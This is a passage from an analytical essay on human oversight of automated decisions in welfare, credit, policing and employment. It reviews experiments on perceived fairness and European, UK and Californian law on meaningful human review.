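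Human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair people thought the procedure was, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate support to the view that it had no effect. The right to contest had a clear positive effect. It accounted for about 14% of the variation in the fairness ratings that the other factors in the model left unexplained. The ratings of Kim's voice and influence are more relevant to autonomy. On a scale from −3 to 3, the averages were:

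| What Kim could contest | Kim had a voice in the process | Kim had influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| The initial decision | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| The decision-maker | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Participants saw Kim as having more of a voice when Kim could contest the decision, but every average rating stayed below zero. An appeal lets Kim speak only after the bank has decided, and participants may have wanted Kim to have a say earlier. In their written answers, 47 of the 267 participants asked for some way to discuss the case with a person.

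The 2025 experiment gave a more favourable result for human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues told 223 people about a city's system for finding illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the software sent warning letters by itself. In the other, it flagged properties and a civil servant evaluated its output before deciding whether to send a letter. Participants thought the civil servant and the software together were more able, benevolent and honest than the software alone, and rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. But even with the civil servant, the average rating for benevolence was slightly negative.

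The researchers think their two results may differ because the human played a different role in each. In the loan story, a person stepped in only when the software's confidence was low, whereas the civil servant made every final decision. The stories and questions also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test, but it fits the argument that a person who merely monitors the software does little for the applicant.

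Neither experiment compared a human who decides without hearing people's views with an automated system that lets people give theirs. That comparison would help show whether being heard matters more than who decides. The loan experiment suggests that the chance to contest a decision matters more than oversight of how it was first made, but it does not show that people are unreasonable to want a human involved. Participants also rated the process as more ethical under one of the two arrangements for contesting decisions than under the other, which the researchers say may mean that people want a human to handle the review.

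The experiments also did not test autonomy directly. Participants judged a situation they had read about, and nobody in the loan experiment made an appeal. A bank that rejected every appeal unread could have earned the same ratings, because participants knew only that Kim could contest the decision. To find out whether an appeal gives applicants any control, researchers would have to follow real cases. If 100 people had good grounds to challenge a refusal, and 20 of them appealed and 15 succeeded, the success rate for appeals would be 75%, but only 15% of the people with good grounds would have had their refusals overturned.

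### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Economists can measure how much people want control by making them pay for it. In an experiment reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), a subject could choose a project and a level of effort herself, or delegate both choices to another participant with different interests. If she delegated, she could require a minimum effort.

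People normally have a practical reason to keep control, which is that someone else might choose badly. To separate this from any value they place on control for its own sake, the researchers found the point at which each subject was indifferent between deciding and delegating. At that point, each arrangement gave her particular chances of winning particular amounts, so the researchers could treat both as lotteries. They then compared the "certainty equivalent" of each lottery, meaning the sure payment that she considered just as good:

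Value of keeping the decision = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

A subject who cares only about money will be indifferent between deciding and delegating only when she values the control lottery and the delegation lottery equally. If a subject is indifferent when she values the control lottery at 100 points and the delegation lottery at 116, keeping the decision must be worth 16 points to her. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of subjects valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit. On average, they gave up more than 16% of the value of the control lottery to keep control, and more when the stakes were higher.

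The experiment is good evidence that people want to decide, and it is harder to dismiss than a questionnaire because subjects had money at stake. But they paid to decide for themselves, and when an agency replaces its software with a caseworker, someone else still decides for the applicant. The experiment therefore supports letting applicants choose between software and a caseworker more than it supports giving everyone a human decision. It also measures what people want, which can differ from what would make them more self-governing. Some subjects may just have enjoyed having power over the other participant.

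People may also accept very little control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small changes may help people take good advice, but an agency could also use it to get staff to accept an algorithm without giving them much control.

For example, suppose the welfare software scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and refuses those above 70. The agency lets the caseworker raise or lower each score by up to two points. If the scores are evenly spread, she can change the result for only about 4% of applicants, or two or three of her 60 files a day. She might well like the software more. But if the man with the missing payslip has a score of 85, she can't reverse his refusal, even if she believes everything in his letter.

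### Citizens who feel they are losing control

The public's autonomy depends on whether people can govern their institutions together. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how people in the United Kingdom feel about this. The 1,198 participants each read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did the work. In others, AI handled routine tasks and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest mentioned the same benefits but also a risk that government would become dependent on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that they could not understand them.

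Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the feeling of having lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description also mentioned one of the risks, that feeling rose to around 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works well and later lose legitimacy as people become aware of its risks.

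The survey measured loss of control through agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". These answers don't measure collective self-government, because all the participants lived under the same government and the descriptions they read were hypothetical. Their answers differed because of what they had just read, not because anyone had gained or lost actual control. The experiment also didn't compare AI alone with AI under human oversight, so it can't show whether adding a caseworker would reassure anyone.

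A government could make citizens feel more in control without giving them more control, for example by publishing favorable descriptions of the people who oversee automated decisions. To measure how much control citizens have over a welfare agency, researchers would need to study what happens when citizens try to change something. If the legislature decided that a missing payslip should no longer count against applicants, researchers could record how long the agency took to stop refusing people on that ground, and whether it needed the supplier's permission to alter the software. They could then compare agencies where caseworkers review each file with agencies where they don't. Caseworkers might apply the new rule before the software was updated, or they might keep following the software's old advice.

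## What current laws require, and which goal they serve

To challenge the refusal of his application in court, the applicant needs a legal provision that gives him a right against a particular organisation. Arguing that he has lost autonomy, or that nobody has answered for a mistake, is not enough. Several laws now require human involvement in automated decisions, but they differ in who must have control, whom that control should benefit, and what happens if it fails.

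### From a French ban to Article 22

The oldest of these rules was meant to serve both goals from the start. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces it to a French act of 1978, which followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link its records on citizens through a single identifier. The parliamentary report on the bill warned that decisions might lose their "humane character". It also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The report accepted that people make mistakes too, so the case for the rule did not depend on people being more accurate than computers.

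The act restricted judges the most. When assessing someone's behaviour, they could not base a decision at all on an automated profile of that person's personality. Djeffal takes this to exclude even software that only supports the decision. Government agencies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. A French judge probably could not have consulted a risk score as the Wisconsin judge did in *Loomis*.

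The European Commission took up the French idea in 1990. It feared that institutions would judge a person solely by his "data shadow" and so leave him unable to influence their decisions. In 1992 it added that officials might give too much weight to a result that looked objective, and so abdicate their responsibilities. The Commission thus used one rule to defend both the applicant's autonomy and the official's responsibility. A 1995 directive required every member state to adopt a version of the rule.

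The rule became more permissive when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. The directive allowed automated decisions under a contract or a law, if there were safeguards. The GDPR added consent as an exception, which the Commission had ruled out in the 1990s. During the GDPR negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to restrict profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and to require a human assessment with an explanation. The final text kept only "solely". The loophole that Wagner criticised, in which a company adds a person who clicks "approve", therefore stems from this choice of wording.

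### The right and its exceptions

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for him or affects him in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with him
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- he has given explicit consent

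The consent exception serves the affected person's autonomy most directly, because it lets him choose to have a machine decide. It works less well for someone applying to a public body, because consent is unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power, according to the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles). The contract exception serves commercial convenience more than autonomy. A borrower may have to let the lender's software decide his application to get a loan, and the exception applies even if he would have preferred a person.

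When a company relies on contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must give the person affected at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights come close to the hearing that defenders of autonomy want, but they apply only after the automated decision. They also support accountability, because the company has to respond to a specific complaint.

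A welfare agency would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 does not list these three rights for that exception. It requires the legislature to provide "suitable measures" but leaves it some choice about what they are. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, therefore tells the public only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention. The applicant would have to check the statute that authorised the software to find out whether he has a right to human intervention.

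Police work falls under a separate rule, Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and guarantees at least human intervention. It makes no exception for consent, which a suspect could hardly give freely.

On Djeffal's reading, Article 22 not only lists rights but also requires anyone who designs an automated decision system to work out which rights and interests the system threatens and choose safeguards to match. A tax authority might keep its fraud-detection criteria secret, because publishing them would help people evade tax, and submit the software to independent oversight instead. That would help an outside body hold the authority accountable, but the taxpayer would know no more about why the authority had picked him. Article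 22 can therefore accommodate either goal, and on Djeffal's reading the designer partly determines the balance between them.

The 2018 update of the Council of Europe's data protection convention expresses the autonomy goal more plainly. It gives people the right, as Djeffal quotes it, not to face a significant automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A caseworker who signed the refusal without consulting the person would not meet this requirement.

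### When does a signature count as human involvement?

In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines meant to close the loophole. Under these guidelines, a controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

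The caseworker meets only part of this test. She has the authority to override the software, and she may well be competent, but she hasn't considered all the relevant data if the applicant's letter is in a database she doesn't see. The law may therefore treat the agency's decisions as solely automated, even though she signs every one. If no statute authorises such decisions, the refusal is probably unlawful, and showing her all the relevant data would help the agency's legal position more than adding another signature.

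The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, uses the word "meaningful" differently. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. It defines effective oversight by its tangible effects, such as preventing harm and making decisions fairer and more accountable. The paper explicitly offers no legal interpretation.

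The same reviewer can meet one definition and not the other. A careful reviewer may check software that is so rarely wrong that she introduces more errors than she corrects. She has the authority, competence and information that the 2018 guidelines require, but she makes the decisions worse, so her oversight is hardly meaningful in the EDPS's sense. The guidelines are the better test of whether she can fairly be held accountable for a refusal, because they concern what she was able to do.

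The EDPS also recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then design the work as if the system were deciding alone. For example, the paper suggests that benefit software should alert an official and hand over the case when it finds conflicting income records or undocumented hardship. Such a rule would probably have sent the case with the missing payslip to an official before the agency refused the claim.

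Involving people formally does not help much if they have no authority. The EDPS illustrates this with the British exam results of 2020, when the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### The ruling on passenger records

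In its 2022 ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the EU's Court of Justice gave the most detailed description so far of what a human reviewer must do. The case concerned a directive that lets police check air passengers' booking data against databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must individually review every match before passing it on.

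The review matters for accuracy. The Court noted that at least five out of six people the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. At that rate, if the software flagged 600 passengers, an officer who approved every match would wrongly pass on at least 500 of them.

The Court also required measures that make the reviewers easier to hold to account. States must give them clear, objective criteria for checking a match and keep records so that others can verify that the process was lawful. The authorities that receive a match should generally prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. These requirements leave officers less room for personal judgement but make the treatment of travellers more consistent. They also answer part of Wagner's criticism of border searches, at least formally, since officers are not allowed to simply follow every lead.

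The Court also held that "pre-determined" criteria exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention or review. It was concerned that such systems might be too opaque for anyone to say why they had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. The Court thus chose human responsibility over learning machines, the two options Matthias described, in this narrow area. But the ruling interprets only one directive and does not ban machine learning from welfare offices.

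Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger brings a challenge, the court must be able to examine the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine them, subject to limits for state security.

### Who makes the decision if a bank buys a score?

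Organisations often divide an automated decision between them. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a German bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but would not disclose how it weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

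The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency that calculated the score would owe no explanation under these rules, and the lender could not give one because it had not calculated the score. Carmen Arroyo faced the same difficulty in the United States with CoreLogic's report on her son.

The judgment also settled a dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people can invoke. Djeffal pointed out in 2020 that if it were only a right, organisations might gamble on people not complaining. The Court called it a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. A prohibition serves accountability better than a right would, because a regulator can act even when someone is too ashamed of their debts to complain.

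But the Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". In that case, the German court had found that the bank almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. The welfare caseworker's record looks similar, since she follows the software's advice in 98% of files, but a court could not tell from that rate alone whether she reads them. It would learn more by asking what she could see and how she reached her decisions.

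### An explanation that the person can use

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in 2025, concerned a woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit check had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result. The benefit applicant, for example, could be told that the software would have recommended granting the benefit if his file had contained a payslip.

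The judgment ties this information to the rights in Article 22, because people can't express a useful view of a decision, or contest it, if they don't understand it. Rubel and colleagues give much the same reason for their practical claim to information. If the company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. A national law therefore can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

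An organisation that violates Article 15 or Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people harmed by the violation can claim compensation. This liability falls mainly on the organisation. In the welfare office, the applicant could claim compensation from the agency without showing that the caseworker was at fault. European data protection law thus avoids turning the overseer into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although the agency could still discipline her.

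Article 22 may still change. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describe the Council's amendments to the GDPR but mention none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance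 but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing text applies in the meantime.

### The AI Act's stated aim

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions autonomy in its introductory recitals, but not in its main rule on human oversight. Recital 27 repeats the principles of the 2019 ethics guidelines that Koulu criticised. One of these, human agency and oversight, means that AI serves people, respects "human dignity and personal autonomy", and remains under appropriate human control. A recital can help a court interpret the law but creates no duty by itself.

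Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The Act lists software that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so the duty would apply to the welfare agency's supplier.

The system must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

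- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or something similar

This covers much of what an overseer needs to be fairly held responsible. But Article 14 does not require her to hear the applicant, give him reasons or decide his case herself. It also does not generally require her to approve each output. Remote biometric identification is an exception, because at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate.

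Some of the listed abilities may be less useful than they sound. A warning about bias made no difference to the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, so awareness of a problem is not much of a safeguard. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica note that "human–machine interface tools" and "stop button" are not traditional legal vocabulary. A stop button makes sense for a machine that might injure someone. In the welfare office, it would prevent further refusals, but someone would still need to reopen the file of the man who has already lost his benefit.

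Article 14 could reasonably be interpreted as serving the autonomy goal because it covers fundamental rights. The EU's Charter protects dignity and private life, and the European Court of Human Rights has treated personal autonomy as an important principle behind the right to private life. Under this interpretation, however, the overseer protects the applicant's autonomy on his behalf, along with his safety, and the applicant isn't given a part in the decision.

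The Act protects autonomy more directly in Article 5, which does not involve overseers. It bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions and are likely to cause them significant harm. The ban would help someone if a chatbot tricked him into signing away his benefit, but not if an agency openly refused it.

### Deployers, explanations and the delay

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. "Support" might include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum, so the agency could argue that 7.5 minutes per file was sufficient. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* similarly criticises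 the Act for being less clear about particular duties than about its general aims.

Article 86 helps the applicant most. He can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if a deployer used the output of one of the Act's listed high-risk systems to make it, it has legal or similarly significant effects, and he thinks it has harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the agency could not avoid the duty by pointing to the caseworker. An explanation serves both autonomy and accountability, since he could use it to understand his situation and a tribunal could test it. But Article 86 doesn't entitle him to a new decision. He would need another law for that, such as the law governing the agency's appeals.

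If a company neglects its duties under Article 14 or 26, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides to what extent public authorities can be fined. People can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The sanctions therefore work mainly between the state and the organisation, and a regulator might fine the supplier while the applicant recovers none of the money he lost.

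The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes the agreement on these dates, and the Society for Computers & Law reports that the amending law passed on 29 June 2026. The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the delay for a welfare agency is 16 months. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the delay also affects the duty to inform people under Article 26(11). Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so applicants will probably get little use from it before the classification rules apply.

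### "Human control" and "human oversight"

The AI Act and the debate on autonomous weapons use similar ideas but different terms. Beck and Burri (2024) compare the two in *From 'Human Control' in International Law to 'Human Oversight' in the New EU Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the handbook edited by Abbink and colleagues. Other scholars count Beck and Burri among those who think oversight is meant to preserve human autonomy, meaning self-determination.

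The legal texts only partly support that view. International law has mainly been concerned with responsibility for the use of force. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted guiding principles under which people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". These are not a treaty, and states still disagree about how much control the principles require. But they make it fairly clear that a person must be involved so that someone remains accountable.

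The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its oversight rules resemble product safety law. The manufacturer must build in the means of intervention, and the organisation using the product must assign someone competent to operate them. The Act's oversight articles don't require this person to be accountable for the outcome.

The wording also matters because "control" suggests that the person determines what happens, at least in outline, while "oversight" can consist of watching a process that runs by itself. Someone who approved each attack would have control in Roff and Moyes's sense if she understood the target and the weapon. An overseer under Article 14 might watch a hundred decisions a minute and intervene in two.

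This could help protect overseers from unfair blame, because a company will find it harder to argue that an overseer was responsible for a decision if the Act doesn't claim that she controls it. But an organisation could use oversight to reassure the public without giving anyone control. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) asks whether the human involvement in the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's law on online platforms is meaningful or only symbolic.

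### A treaty that names both goals separately

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence separates the two goals most clearly. Article 7 requires states to take measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of AI systems. Article 9 requires them to take measures to ensure accountability and responsibility when those systems harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention's explanatory report describes autonomy as people's capacity for self-determination, including control over how AI affects their lives.

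Article 8 of the convention requires transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risks, but doesn't tie them to either goal. Article 5 covers the public's autonomy by requiring states to protect democratic processes, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Article 14 requires that people affected by AI have enough information to contest decisions that the AI made or substantially informed.

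The convention names the goals separately, which makes it harder for a government to claim that achieving one also achieves the other. A state that introduced strict liability for wrongful refusals would still have to explain what it had done for the applicants' autonomy. But the convention leaves the choice of measures to the states and does not require a caseworker to read a file. States can also decide how to deal with private companies that are not acting for a public authority.

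The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. Even for them, the main international check is a conference of the parties that reviews their reports. The applicant would usually need a national law that puts Article 7 or Article 9 into practice.

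### The United Kingdom's test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote the regulators' idea of meaningful involvement into statute. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. In late January 2026, the official statute website still marked these articles as not yet in force, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* now lists the old Article 22 as repealed and replaced.

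Under the Act, organisations also no longer need consent, a contract or a special law to make most solely automated decisions. Strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A British agency could therefore fully automate decisions about an income-based benefit more easily than decisions about a disability benefit.

In return, the safeguards apply to every significant, solely automated decision, including those a statute authorises. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For a welfare applicant, this list is more specific than the "suitable measures" the EU requires when a law authorises the decision. The UK thus gives him less say over whether a machine decides his case, but requires that he be able to contest the decision afterwards.

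The test has one unusual weakness, because the Secretary of State can make regulations declaring whether particular cases have meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve these regulations, which gives the public's representatives some control. But a minister could use this power to treat a few seconds of review as meaningful, and the safeguards would then no longer apply to decisions reviewed that way.

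### Work on digital platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive is more specific than the AI Act about which decisions a person must make. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that would harm the worker equally.

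Workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. For example, a courier who lost his account because the software counted a traffic delay as poor performance could explain the delay to the contact person and, if he requested a review, would be owed a reply within two weeks.

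The directive also protects the overseer, which few other laws do. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the systems and override their decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These rules support the overseer's judgement, although their purpose is to protect platform workers. A caseworker who departed from the software's advice six times a day would be better protected under such rules than under the AI Act, which requires her to have authority but doesn't mention reprisals.

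Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. This gives workers some influence over the rules as well as their individual cases, similar to the control that Danaher and others want citizens to have over public institutions.

### California's law on automated firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Most of the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, is about whether employers can justify their decisions. According to Sen. McNerney's office, though, the bill's author promised that AI would "remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", which sounds like a defence of autonomy.

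From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. That person can use the data that produced the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that turns out to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that nobody can corroborate.

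The choice of evidence is a weakness. Suppose warehouse software marks an employee as idle because her scanner was broken. If her manager checks the scanner's records, they will match the software's conclusion because the software relied on them. He would discover the mistake only if he asked her or checked other evidence, and the law does not require him to hear her side before dismissing her.

Afterwards, the employer must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the software, that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. On request, she can get a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. An earlier version of the bill would have given her a copy of the last 12 months of those data (drafts on CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

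California's No Robo Bosses Act makes it easier to prove a violation of its rules on human review. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This serves accountability, because the employer has the records. But National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the term.

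Employees can't easily start that litigation themselves. The drafts on CalMatters also show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has to enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A large employer that wrongly dismissed 100 people would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, although a court could also order other remedies.

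The governor had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, and required employers to give notice before using most systems. Under the new law, an applicant rejected by an employer's software has no right to human review, even though he may never get a chance to show what he can do.

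### Provisions by goal and beneficiary

The table classifies the main provisions by what they require in practice. A provision is marked "Both" if the affected person can use it to influence or understand a decision and it also requires an organisation to justify itself to someone.

| Provision | Who must have control or act | Goal it mainly serves | Main beneficiary | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
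| GDPR Article 22 | A reviewer with real authority; the affected person, where he can consent | Both | Affected person | Fines and compensation |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation, which must explain its method | Autonomy, and through it the ability to contest | Affected person | Fines and compensation |
| Passenger records directive, as the Court reads it | An official who reviews every match | Accountability and accuracy | Travellers | Courts can examine the criteria |
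| AI Act Article 14 | The provider, which must make oversight possible | Safety and fundamental rights | Everyone the system puts at risk | Fines |
| AI Act Article 26 | A trained overseer with authority and support | Safety; the logs also help accountability | Everyone the system puts at risk | Fines |
| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer, which must explain its decision | Both | Affected person | A complaint to the authority |
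| Framework Convention Article 7 | Left to each state | Autonomy | Individuals | Review by other states |
| Framework Convention Article 9 | Left to each state | Accountability | People whom AI harms | Review by other states |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | A person who intervenes on request | Both | Affected person | Fines and compensation |
| Platform Work Directive | A human who decides on accounts; protected overseers | Both | Workers, and to some extent overseers | Correction or compensation; fines |
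| California SB 947 | A person who corroborates the output | Accountability and accuracy | Employees | $500 per violation and court orders |

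## Whether one legal standard can serve both goals

A legislature could replace these overlapping rules with one test of whether an overseer is really in a position to decide. Alternatively, it could settle why it wants a human involved and then choose the mechanism, or it could write separate rules for accountability and autonomy. The welfare office is a good test case for each approach. Its caseworker already signs every decision, but the agency still refused the man with the missing payslip.

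### A test of the overseer's position

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, most of which are matters of degree. For example, the less time a person has for the task, the more likely she is to be a rubber stamp. The last column shows how the criteria apply to the caseworker.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She has little time for the task | Doubtful: 7.5 minutes per file |
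| Qualification | She lacks the skills for it | Probably passes on benefit law, perhaps not on how the software fails |
| Liability | She bears heavy liability if the system fails | Passes if the agency pays for mistakes |
| Support | She gets little help with demanding or distressing work | Depends on the agency |
| Adaptation | She has to adapt to the system | Fails: her work consists of responding to a score |
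| Information | She lacks relevant information | Fails: the applicant's letter is in another database |
| Agency | She can't change decisions, or hardly ever does | Doubtful: she has the authority but uses it in 2% of files |

Wagner doesn't weight the criteria or set a pass mark. A court could not sensibly add up scores on them, because an excellent counselling service doesn't make up for a missing letter.

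Two of the criteria could also mislead a court. Heavy liability is a warning sign because a company may employ someone mainly to absorb it, but Wagner also thinks people with more agency should accept more liability. A surgeon, for example, has a lot of both. The court should therefore ask whether the caseworker's liability exceeds her control. Wagner also thinks someone who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. But a low override rate proves little by itself, and a welfare office that had to show a higher one could have her reverse recommendations that hardly matter.

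Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk
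- self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through
- fitting intentions: she wants to do what her role requires

The caseworker has causal power over the decision to refuse the applicant because she can change it to a grant, but she has no such power over the rule about payslips. She lacks epistemic access because she doesn't know that the letter exists. For Sterz and colleagues, she needs to know enough to spot the mistake, though her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

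Self-control is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues would count a worker who hits a stop button in a split second as self-controlled, but not someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The caseworker might have self-control when she reviews her fifth file of the day but no longer have it by her fiftieth.

A caseworker's intentions depend partly on her employer. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview, and who may neglect the first duty for the second. A caseworker with a quota has a similar conflict. Making her answer for her decisions may make her more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues also worry that having to report every override could discourage her from overriding at all.

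This worry also arises about real welfare software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. The public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register can't show caseworkers' working conditions. Caseworkers might be short of time, and might have to justify each departure from Avola's advice to quality-assurance staff. The participant raised these as possibilities and had not observed them. A court applying either test would need to find out whether caseworkers actually work under such conditions.

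### What passing the test would achieve

Suppose the agency puts the letter on the caseworker's screen, gives her 20 minutes per file and stops penalising overrides. She now meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and does well on Wagner's seven criteria.

For accountability, this is a large gain. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough to make a person morally responsible, and summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If she now ignores the letter, a tribunal can fairly blame her, even if she fails the fourth condition, fitting intentions. A caseworker who refuses people out of spite is a terrible overseer but fully responsible for the refusals. A law that made accountability depend on *effective* oversight would therefore risk excusing overseers with the worst intentions.

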